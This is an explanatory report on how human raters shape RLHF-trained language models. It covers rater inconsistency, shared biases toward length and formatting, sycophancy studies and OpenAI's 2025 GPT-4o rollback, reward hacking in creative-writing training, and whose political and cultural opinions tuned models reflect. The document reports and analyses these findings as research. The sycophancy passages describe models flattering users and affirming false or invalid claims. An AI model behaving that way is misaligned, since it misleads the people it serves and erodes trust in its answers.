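Unclear instructions make the problem worse. OpenAI told raters to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but Coyne observes that raters could not tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgement. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, OpenAI told raters to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Some disagreement may therefore come from raters interpreting the instructions differently. Coyne proposes collecting judgements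 of different qualities separately, with a suitable role for raters in each. He leaves open who should decide how much each quality counts.

### Raters who contradict themselves

All three roles assume that a rater's choice expresses some view. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions to argue that it often doesn't. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and answered only because someone had asked. Other people form a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

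So an apparent minority may not be real. Suppose 60 of the 100 raters in the stain example always want the numbered steps, while the other 40 don't care and pick at random. On average, 20 of the 40 will pick the steps, which produces the same 80 to 20 split even though nobody prefers the two sentences. As in the Pell Grant example, asking everyone again would reveal the difference. About half of the 40 would switch, whereas 20 raters who really preferred the two sentences would choose them again.

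Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies. The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate each of 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, with 64% written to fall at the middle three of eleven levels of harm.

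In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater gave identical replies from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One rater scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, 14 a view formed on the spot, four confusion or inattention, and one a real but unsettled opinion.

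The 44 cases illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is, because the researchers selected them for their large gaps. Their broader estimates for PRISM differ. In the main analysis, 19.9% of 683 similar pairs had gaps of at least 15 points, compared with 54.9% of 43,933 pairs in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold. Only 65 of the 136 pairs behind the lower figure had identical replies, and a rater may have good reason to score different replies differently.

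PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the researchers looked for prompts that meant the same thing in different words. They found three such pairs, and a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the reworded version. Three pairs is a very small sample, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

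The paper overstates the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters, both in claiming that it flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and in claiming that it moves mean ratings by more than 13 points. The researchers split raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, and the more consistent half's ratings averaged 13.19 points higher. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

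To test the labels, they repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the labels of 17 prompts compared with drawing from all raters, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 prompts out of 150, but a developer who filtered out inconsistent raters would see only the 17 changes, or 11.3%. Even that is probably higher than in ordinary data, because the labels of borderline prompts change most easily.

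A deeper problem is how this analysis defines inconsistency. It measures how much a rater's scores vary across all the prompts on a theme, such as self-harm, relative to random groups of that rater's scores. It doesn't test whether the rater gives the same answer twice. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who scores everything about self-harm near 100 will look more consistent than one who separates a worried parent's question from a request for methods. The second rater will also give lower scores on average. The link that Ghafouri and colleagues report between inconsistency and leniency may therefore partly reflect finer judgement. If it does, filtering would remove thoughtful dissent along with noise.

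They also acknowledge limits to the argument. Preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better, and someone who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a reward model can reasonably learn. They did not train a reward model on filtered data, so they don't know whether filtering would improve one. Their task, rating harmful prompts, also differs quite a bit from comparing two ordinary answers.

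The paper's practical suggestion to repeat some items is easier to accept. Repeating 5% of a 10,000-item job would add 500 ratings, or $250 at 50 cents each, and would show which raters give stable answers. It would not show when raters consistently understand a word differently from each other. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may pass every repeat test, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values.

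A shift in judgement that many raters share can reverse a majority between two replies, whereas random choices can't. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that stressful work could cause such a shift, for instance if raters who label distressing material all day begin to favour replies that offer quick emotional validation. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove it. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it.

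Recruiting a demographically balanced pool would solve only part of the problem. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that traits such as education, politics and experience of online abuse explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the traits were allowed to interact. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%, though Li and colleagues point out that prompts were bound to account for most of the variation. Two raters who match on every census category may still disagree a good deal. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise found that such traits barely predict which raters are inconsistent.

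### How much human raters still decide

By late 2026, human comparisons are one of several training signals. Developers can also use rewards that a program can check, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model ranks the answers. Coyne calls AI feedback a major new trend and cites early studies in which it matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks. It also costs much less. In one version, Constitutional AI, the grading model applies a written list of principles.

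A single grader with a single set of principles has no 80 to 20 split to merge, so the criticism has a different target. If the principles call for the shortest complete answer, the two sentences about the stain could win even though 80% of raters would have picked the steps. Influence shifts to whoever wrote the principles and to the grading model's interpretation of them, which Coyne traces to its pretraining text. The developer usually writes the principles, though some projects have asked the public to. Minorities could do better or worse than under a vote.

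Human raters keep some indirect influence over AI graders. Developers check these graders by comparing their rankings with people's, so a grader that passes may reproduce the raters' habits, including their reactions to wording. Ghafouri and colleagues add that people can endorse abstract principles without having thought about them, and may respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". If a developer trains on ratings left in the product, the raters are at least users, but the ratings leave out users who don't bother to click and people who have given up on the product.

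Public accounts do not show how much weight each source carries. Ghafouri and colleagues say human preference data may become less important but remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, published in late September 2026, still describes paid workers in managed labelling operations as the source of RLHF labels. Neither paper gives proportions, and some of the tests proposed in the second require data that only developers hold. Coyne finds that technical reports often explain their choices about raters partially, implicitly or not at all.

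OpenAI's account of 40 contractors in 2022 is therefore a poor guide to how a current model learned its behaviour. Human raters probably also influence some of a model's behaviours more than others. Their influence should be slight where a program can check the answer, and greater on tone or borderline safety questions, which give developers the most reason to ask people and leave the most room for disagreement.

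## Traits that most raters reward

RLHF can produce behaviour that people dislike even when the raters agree. In the stain example, the numbered steps open with a line of reassurance. Suppose each of the 100 raters would value the answer half a point more without that line after washing the shirt. But the line is pleasant on a first reading, which adds a full point to the answer's appeal, so all 100 pick the version with the reassurance. The median, majority, average and Borda count rules all give the same result, because there is no minority to weight differently.

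This is a shared bias, an error or passing attraction that moves nearly every rater's choice in the same direction. A fairer voting rule or a separate model for each user could help the 20 raters who want two sentences. Neither would remove the reassurance, because a model trained on only one rater's choices would also learn to give it.

The answer a person quickly prefers when reading two side by side may differ from their considered preference, which is what they would pick after acting on the answers, checking them or reading many more like them. Asking a rater the same question twice exposes unstable preferences but not a shared bias, because the rater makes the same quick choice again. The considered preference can also be the worse guide, since someone may come to resent a correction that was true.

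### Length and formatting

Length is the easiest trait to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied RLHF to small Llama models in three settings. The preferences came from human raters in the WebGPT setting, from upvotes on a technical forum in another, and from an automatic procedure for generating better and worse replies in the third. Answers grew longer in all three settings, with the average WebGPT answer going from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

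To measure how much of the rise in reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores before and after training within each band. They attributed any gain that did not appear within bands to longer answers. This was about 98% of the total for WebGPT, 73% for the automatic data and 47% for the forum. The WebGPT figure relies on few comparable answers, because lengths before and after training barely overlapped. With a heavier KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, length still explained about 85%.

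They then replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, up to a target. Language models acting as judges preferred the result to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. Such judges may themselves favour long answers, but they weren't choosing on length alone, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer answers and won only 48% of the time.

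In all three datasets, raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation disappeared. The model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing gives 50%, so it had learned little besides length. Another training scheme halved the correlation without losing accuracy, so part of the correlation came from how the model was trained, not from the raters' preferences.

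Pooled data can't show whether every rater slightly prefers long answers or a small majority strongly prefers them. Rewarding length probably causes two problems. The 20 raters who want two sentences are outvoted, and even the other 80 may get more steps than they would have chosen. Some of the extra length also adds useful information.

Raters also seem to reward formatting. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, cite earlier findings that raters and reward models favour lists, bold text, links and emojis. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) suggests this is because raters come disproportionately from technical and educated groups, who like well-organised text. If so, the bias comes from the people developers hire, and other readers may not share it.

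Developers can correct for response length without changing the voting rule, because a program can count words. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, includes a penalty that grows with length.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is harder to measure. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Anthropic had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, then used these labels to predict which answers raters chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

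Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a stress test, because they had selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts for its high score on a reward model.

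Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and a well-written argument for a false claim sometimes convinced them. They weren't being flattered, since they had not stated the misconceptions themselves. Collecting more votes helps with these errors only when most raters are right.

Some, but not all, kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, and the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and imitation training probably contribute too.

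The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later, because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In this report's terms, OpenAI had trained the model on quick preferences when it wanted considered ones.

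OpenAI gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers found its behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released it.

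That sequence fits a shared bias well. The testers who objected were specialists who had spent a long time with the model, while the ratings came from people reacting to one reply at a time. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresh data. It published no comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings. The case also doesn't show that all feedback rewards flattery, since one reward signal had restrained the flattery that another encouraged.

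The bias looks less universal in later measurements. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as a fault only when the user's claim needs correction or qualification. An AI grader, which matched human judgements about 92% of the time, scored how agreeable each answer was in three sets of human comparisons. The last column below shows how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

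| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Visitors to a public website strongly favoured answers that agreed with invalid moral claims. The raters for Community Alignment, sampled from five countries to study differing values, slightly disfavoured such answers. If everyone shared this weakness, it should appear in all three datasets. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so we can't attribute the contrast to the raters alone, but recruitment and instructions plausibly matter.

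Bhattacharjee and colleagues take the small overall margins as evidence against the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter. This is only partly convincing, because optimisation magnifies small margins. Excluding ties, the preferred answer in HH-RLHF was the more agreeable one 59% of the time. That rate corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of 0.35 points, which at λ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by about 35. A reward model also scores many other differences between real answers, so this figure illustrates scale and is not a forecast.

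Some sycophancy occurs without further training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Conversation history from a different person also raised it, while long neutral text lowered it slightly.

### Showy prose and bland prose

People complain about models' prose in two opposite ways, that it is showy and that it is bland. The complaint about showiness comes mainly from essayists. The blogger Nostalgebraist used the term "eyeball kick" for the striking images that crowd the stories of R1, a model from early 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* builds on this with a parody, "Her lips were the whispering echo of a granite conundrum", which sounds literary at first but means nothing. The essayist guesses that RLHF is responsible, because raters with little literary training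 reward such tricks and the model learns to repeat them.

Experts and general readers judge models' prose differently. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran a blind test with passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. Writers with graduate training in creative writing produced some of the passages, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro produced the others. Twenty-eight people with the same training and 516 college-educated general readers judged the writing quality.

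Experts chose the AI passage in about 27% of their comparisons, and general readers chose it in about 57% of theirs. These percentages come from odds ratios of 0.13 for the experts and 1.82 for the general readers. Each ratio divides the odds of picking the AI passage by the odds of picking the human one, so its square root is the ordinary odds of picking the AI passage.

These results support the essayists, but the researchers also trained GPT-4o further on each author's complete works, which removed many of its clichés. Experts then chose the AI passage 58% of the time, and general readers 70%. If general readers had been rewarding the clichés, removing them should have made those readers choose the AI passage less often. It seems more likely that they had tolerated the clichés. However, the extra training also changed other things, and nobody directly compared AI passages from before and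 after it.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same pattern, with the gap between experts and general readers on quality shrinking from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points after further training. Its design closely resembles that of Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, so it may not be independent evidence. Older studies compared in *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also found a difference by expertise, with average readers tending to favour AI text and literary experts favouring professional writers.

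The AI poems that win blind tests are often plain. Read Max's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* quotes a 2024 study by Porter and Machery, who suggested that non-experts prefer AI poems because simple poems are easier to understand. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), participants who didn't know the source rated AI poems 5.30 out of 7 and human poems 4.18.

The newsletter Read Max doubts that such tests measure taste at all, arguing that people want to prefer human writing, so they guess which text is human and then prefer it. *Beauty Is Human* partly fits this, since each extra rating point went with an 11.5-point higher chance of judging a poem human. But participants rated the poems first, so they may equally have inferred a human author from a good poem. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which used answers from online platforms, people judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3%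 of comparisons and still preferred it in 60.4%. Asking both questions on one screen may have influenced the replies, but a wish to prefer human writing can't explain that result.

The idea that RLHF optimises for the median rater is better at predicting bland prose than showy prose. Suppose five raters would ideally like 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 striking images on a page. The median rater wants two, and Borda count also tends to favour a moderate number. No reasonable way of combining the raters' considered preferences would choose a page with twenty images, because that is more than any of them wants.

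Showy prose needs another explanation. Raters may like each literary image at first glance and tire of them only later. The reward model may also extrapolate. If the raters saw only pages with zero, one or two images, most would favour the page with more, and the model could then score a page with twenty higher still.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists faults that its method penalised during training on creative writing. They include circular dialogue that only sounds profound, stories in which a whole society is a metaphor for one emotional lesson, garbled fragments, and stray foreign characters. Even untrained readers would be unlikely to prefer the last two, which suggests that some of the faults came from the reward model's errors rather than from anyone's taste.

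The two complaints can also apply to the same text. Astral Codex Ten quotes another critic, Coagulopath, who says R1 draws on some 20 to 30 stock images. Each image may be striking in its sentence, but a reader of ten stories finds them predictable. This resembles the loss of diversity described earlier.

### When a device wears out

Zamaraeva and colleagues studied a smaller mannerism, the phrase "rather than", which was about seven times as common in language-research papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. In two datasets of human comparisons, answers containing the phrase had 1.37 and 1.24 times the odds of being chosen, after allowing for length. A 1.37-fold increase in the odds would raise a 50% chance of being chosen to 58%. Four reward models also scored sentences higher with their "rather than" clause than with a neutral clause of the same length.

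Two researchers then judged individual uses without knowing which year they came from. One found 11.5% of the sampled uses from 2026 papers annoying and the other 8.3%, while both found almost none from 2019 annoying. Only 13 of the 116 uses that annoyed at least one researcher annoyed both. But if each use has a 10% chance of annoying a reader, a paper with eight uses has a 57% chance of annoying that reader at least once. The researchers estimate that about half of 2026 papers contain a use that annoys a given reader.

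Raters who compare two single answers can't tell how annoying the phrase becomes with repetition, because they see it only once or twice. They find it careful or clear and slightly favour the answer that contains it. The evidence is still indirect, because the two annoyed readers had written the study and expected the result, and neither had rated the chatbot answers. A proper test would have the same people compare single answers, then judge them again after weeks of reading similar ones.

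### Rival causes and how to separate them

A model may also have picked up a mannerism from its pretraining text or from the examples it imitated. Zamaraeva and colleagues checked this by following Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, through its training stages. The model used "rather than" no more often after preference training than after imitation training, while commercial models used it much more often. Preference training therefore does not necessarily create this habit, though commercial preference data might.

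Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tracked two other families of open models through training, testing them as both writers and judges of stories. The models' writing became more predictable, but as judges they barely shifted toward favouring predictable stories, although length did influence their judgments more. An AI grader may therefore pass on a bias toward length without adding much preference for predictable prose.

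Developers' written rules are another possible cause. One public dataset assigned instructions to models at random, so differences between its groups can be attributed to the instructions. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that telling models to be honest instead of helpful raised the odds of their using "rather than" by 15%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI graders whose criteria either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points, even though no human rater chose between answers. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that rules can cause sycophancy but not how often they do. An equivalent experiment with human raters would keep the same people and change their instructions.

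Raters' familiarity with AI text also matters. Most people identify AI text at about the rate of chance, according to research reviewed in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), but people who use language models daily for writing can identify AI non-fiction accurately and point to specific cues. These users may be tired of stylistic devices that newcomers still enjoy. Showing both groups the same passages would help to distinguish faults in the text from readers' fatigue with its style.

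To tell whether a trait is rewarded because raters share a bias or because of how their choices are combined, a developer could fit a separate reward model to each rater's choices. If long answers or flattery score highly for some raters and poorly for others, the pooled model is overriding a minority. If they score highly for nearly everyone, combining the choices differently won't help, and the developer should ask the same raters again after they have had time to use the answers. Some may still choose the long or flattering answer, which would then be a considered preference.

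## Whose opinions tuned models express

Most raters may like a tidy list, but people disagree about abortion, religion and gun control. Pollsters have asked large samples of the public about such subjects, and researchers can ask a language model the same questions to see whose answers its own resemble. In this research, a model's "opinions" are only patterns in its output.

### How to score a match

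Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls of Americans. They gave each model each question with lettered options and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter as the next piece of text. To get the model's answer distribution, they left out the option to refuse and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one. The distribution for a group, such as Democrats or people over 65, is the share of its members who chose each option.

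The score depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Moving all of it one step, say from "a great deal" to "a fair amount", costs 1. The lowest possible cost is called the 1-Wasserstein distance, WD. For a question with N ordered options, the score is

1 − WD / (N − 1),

averaged over all the questions. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical. A score of 0 means they sit at opposite ends of the scale on every question.

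Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 on each of ten yes-or-no questions. Four imaginary models would score as follows:

| How the model answers | Score |
|---|---|
| 60% majority answer, 40% minority answer | 1.0 |
| Each answer half the time | 0.9 |
| Always the majority answer | 0.6 |
| Always the minority answer | 0.4 |

A model that gives the majority answer all ten times still scores well below one that answers by coin toss. The 40% who disagree with the majority would never get their own view from it.

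If a model always gives the same answer to a question, WD is the average number of steps between that answer and the answers people gave. The median answer minimizes this average. Suppose 35% of people choose the first of four options, 25% the second, 10% the third and 30% the fourth. A model that always gives the most popular answer, the first, scores 0.55, while one that always gives the median answer, the second, scores 0.65. A model could therefore match the median citizen on every question and still get a mediocre score.

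A score below 1 isn't obviously a fault in the model. To score 1 on the ten questions, a chatbot would have to tell a random 40% of its users the opposite of what it tells everyone else, which few people would want. Santurkar and colleagues offer their scores as a way to examine models and warn developers against blindly optimising for them. Knowing which groups a model is closest to is often more informative than knowing how high it scores.

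The multiple-choice format has other weaknesses. Developers often train models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, but the models in this study chose to refuse as little as 1% to 2% of the time. The polls may therefore bring out leanings that a chatbot's users would seldom see. The results held up when the researchers changed the prompt template and shuffled the options, but this test did not involve rewording the questions. Poll answers also may not predict what a model writes when someone asks for help with an essay on gun control, and Santurkar and colleagues leave that question open.

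### Base and tuned models on American polls

The study covered nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The opinions of each of 60 demographic groups were closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model's answers were. For most models, the gap with the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

The scores below compare a base model from each company with a model tuned on human feedback:

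| Political group | OpenAI base (davinci) | OpenAI tuned (text-davinci-003) | AI21 base (j1-grande) | AI21 tuned (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

The opinions of OpenAI's base model were closest to those of moderates, and its tuned model's were closest to those of liberals. But the tuned model matched every group less closely than the base model did, including liberals, for whom the drop was smallest.

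The ten-question example suggests why, since strong optimisation can turn a modest majority into near-uniform output. The answers from text-davinci-003 fit this pattern. On most questions, the model put more than 99% of its probability on one option, including more than 99% on approval of Joe Biden. Its answers resembled the most common answers among liberals and moderates, without the disagreement within those groups.

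AI21's tuned model also moved slightly toward liberals relative to conservatives, but it stayed closest to moderates. So tuning on human feedback doesn't always change which group a model matches best.

The tuned OpenAI models were also closer to well-educated people with high incomes, while the base models were closer to people with low incomes. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the first group resembles the contractors who worked on InstructGPT. They don't conclude that the contractors caused the pattern, because OpenAI has not published the data behind its commercial models or said who the raters were. The two OpenAI models in the table may also differ in more than their preference training. Every model, including the base models, was a poor match for some groups, such as widowed people and those over 65.

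Most models came somewhat closer to a particular group's opinions when told to answer as a member of that group. But this tended to help all groups by a similar amount, so the gaps in how well models matched different groups remained.

### Countries, languages and dialects

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues extended this kind of comparison to countries, using 2,556 questions from international surveys. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* summarises their result as a consistently weaker match with the Global South than with Western nations. They tested only a finished model, Claude, so their result can't show which stage of training caused the difference.

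Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared nine open models at successive stages of training. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and tuned versions of the two. For three of the four finished chatbots, the nine included the version from after imitation training but before preference training.

In one dialect test, models had to work out the secret word from transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English. Mistral's base model succeeded about 8% of the time in each dialect. Imitation training raised one version's accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Across all the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Preference training then had a much smaller effect, though it gave one model a further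 significant gain in American English only.

Speakers of all three dialects were better off with the tuned model than with the base model, so whether tuning left anyone worse off depends on the comparison, as it did for the users who wanted two sentences about the stain. The small gap at the start is also partly an artefact of low accuracy, because a model that is right 8% of the time can't show a gap much above 8 points. Imitation training may therefore have exposed differences already present from pretraining as well as adding new ones.

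Tuning had better results across languages than across dialects. On a reading-comprehension test in nine languages, it improved most scores and never significantly lowered one, although the developers intended to build English chatbots. A second test gave mixed results, which Ryan and colleagues trace to the imitation data. About 13% of Tülu 2's examples were not in English, and the model improved in most languages. Zephyr's examples were 99.9% English, and its accuracy fell significantly in six of the nine languages.

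To measure opinions, they used 245 of the international survey questions, answered by people in seven countries. They scored the match with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ignores the order of the options. This measure would give the always-majority model in the ten-question example 0.76 instead of 0.6, so scores from the two studies aren't comparable. Every tuned model moved closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but there was no such shift relative to opinion in Australia, Brazil and Germany.

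Three of the four chatbots learned from GPT-4's preferences, with no human raters at that stage. A chatbot can therefore tilt toward American opinion without a majority of American raters, perhaps because GPT-4 or the imitation examples already tilted that way.

One of these chatbots, Starling, has a public reward model, so Ryan and colleagues could test that model's preferences directly. When a reply stated where the speaker came from, the reward model scored English-speaking Western countries higher than countries in Africa and the Middle East. On 554 opinionated questions about countries, taken from Reddit, it rated 99.4% of other countries less favourably than the United States on average. Yet Starling, which was trained with this reward model, did not appear to pick up the bias. One possible reason is that training rewards only the kinds of reply that its prompts elicit, and few prompts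 ask a chatbot where it comes from. Bias in a reward model therefore suggests that the chatbot may be biased too, but the chatbot has to be tested separately.

### Letting different people choose the model

None of these studies varied the raters, but researchers can do so after the fact with PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings in which Ghafouri and colleagues found people contradicting themselves. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants saw replies from up to four models to their opening message and scored each reply on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

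The ranking of models depended on who scored them and on the subject of the conversation. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Zephyr did well on controversial topics but not in open conversation, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Random samples of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance.

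Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a panel choose one model for everybody. They drew panels of 10 to 100 people from representative samples of Americans and Britons. Other panels consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. Each panel chose the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers measured how the wider population and groups outside the panel had rated that model. The pool of ratings and models was the same each time, so differences between kinds of panel came from who was on them.

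Small panels were more likely to choose models that served people poorly. Panels drawn from a single group tended to choose models that people outside the group liked less. In the American sample, all-male panels served the population less well than representative panels of the same size. All-white panels appeared to serve the population as a whole better than representative panels did, while leaving non-white people worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would therefore have preferred the all-white panels.

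No model came close to satisfying everyone. When the model Americans chose most often was among the opening replies, they preferred it about 45% of the time. With four replies, chance would give 25%. Some of the other 55% presumably reflects a weak reply to a particular question, since the same person might prefer that model on the next one. Still, the result fits poorly with the idea of a typical user whom one model could please.

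### Training on different people's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different people's ratings rather than choosing among finished models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then used DPO to train seven small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In the first experiment, they varied only whose ratings they used for training, with the same number from each group.

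| Raters whose models they compared | Quality measured | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Training on everyone's ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.083 and cut toxicity by about 0.242. The choice of raters shifted emotional awareness more than half as much as training itself did, but shifted toxicity only about a seventh as much. These ratios are rough because the runs used different amounts of data.

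This is the most direct evidence here that raters' identity affects the trained model. It is less clear whether each group got the model it wanted, because GPT-4o-mini judged the results. Conservative participants had 27% greater odds than liberal ones of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% greater odds than white ones. GPT-4o-mini then gave lower marks to the models trained on conservative and Black participants' ratings. Those models may have been less emotionally aware, or they may have shown awareness in ways that GPT-4o-mini doesn't recognise. GPT-4o-mini agreed with two human experts on 85% of judgements in a test of 50 replies, but the original groups did not rate the new models.

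Raters within each group also often disagreed with each other. On toxicity, agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44 on a standard measure where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on "conservative ratings" therefore still merges many conflicting judgements.

In another experiment, Ali and colleagues kept the full set of raters and changed how they handled disagreement about toxicity:

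| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each reply, rounded | −0.229 |
| The most common rating for each reply | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each reply | −0.146 |
| Only replies with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement carries useful information that a majority vote discards. The amount of data explains part of the pattern. Each reply had about three ratings, so using every rating gives roughly three times as many labels as a vote, and about 85% of replies drew some disagreement, which left few for the unanimous condition. But averaging also left one label per reply and did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the number of labels doesn't seem to explain the whole pattern.

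The vote did hardly better than picking one rater, probably because three people using a five-point scale will often give three different ratings, and the researchers broke ties at random.

Ordinary RLHF resembles the first row of the table more than the third, since it trains on individual choices without first taking a vote on each pair. The experiment is therefore better evidence against cleaning disagreement out of the data than against pooling raters. It also suggests that training on the majority's choice for each pair, as Xiao and colleagues propose, could satisfy voting theory but produce a worse model. However, lower toxicity does not mean that minority preferences are represented more fairly, and the models had more toxicity to reduce than a normal chatbot because the researchers chose versions without safety filters.

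### Replies that raters never see

A better choice of raters helps only if the replies they compare differ in ways that matter to them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), by a team based mainly at Meta, found that the replies often don't. In its example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model hardly ever writes the religious reply, raters will rarely get the chance to choose it.

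The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and picked one of four replies to each. One was a Llama model's default reply, and the researchers had selected the other three so that two expressed opposing values and one was balanced.

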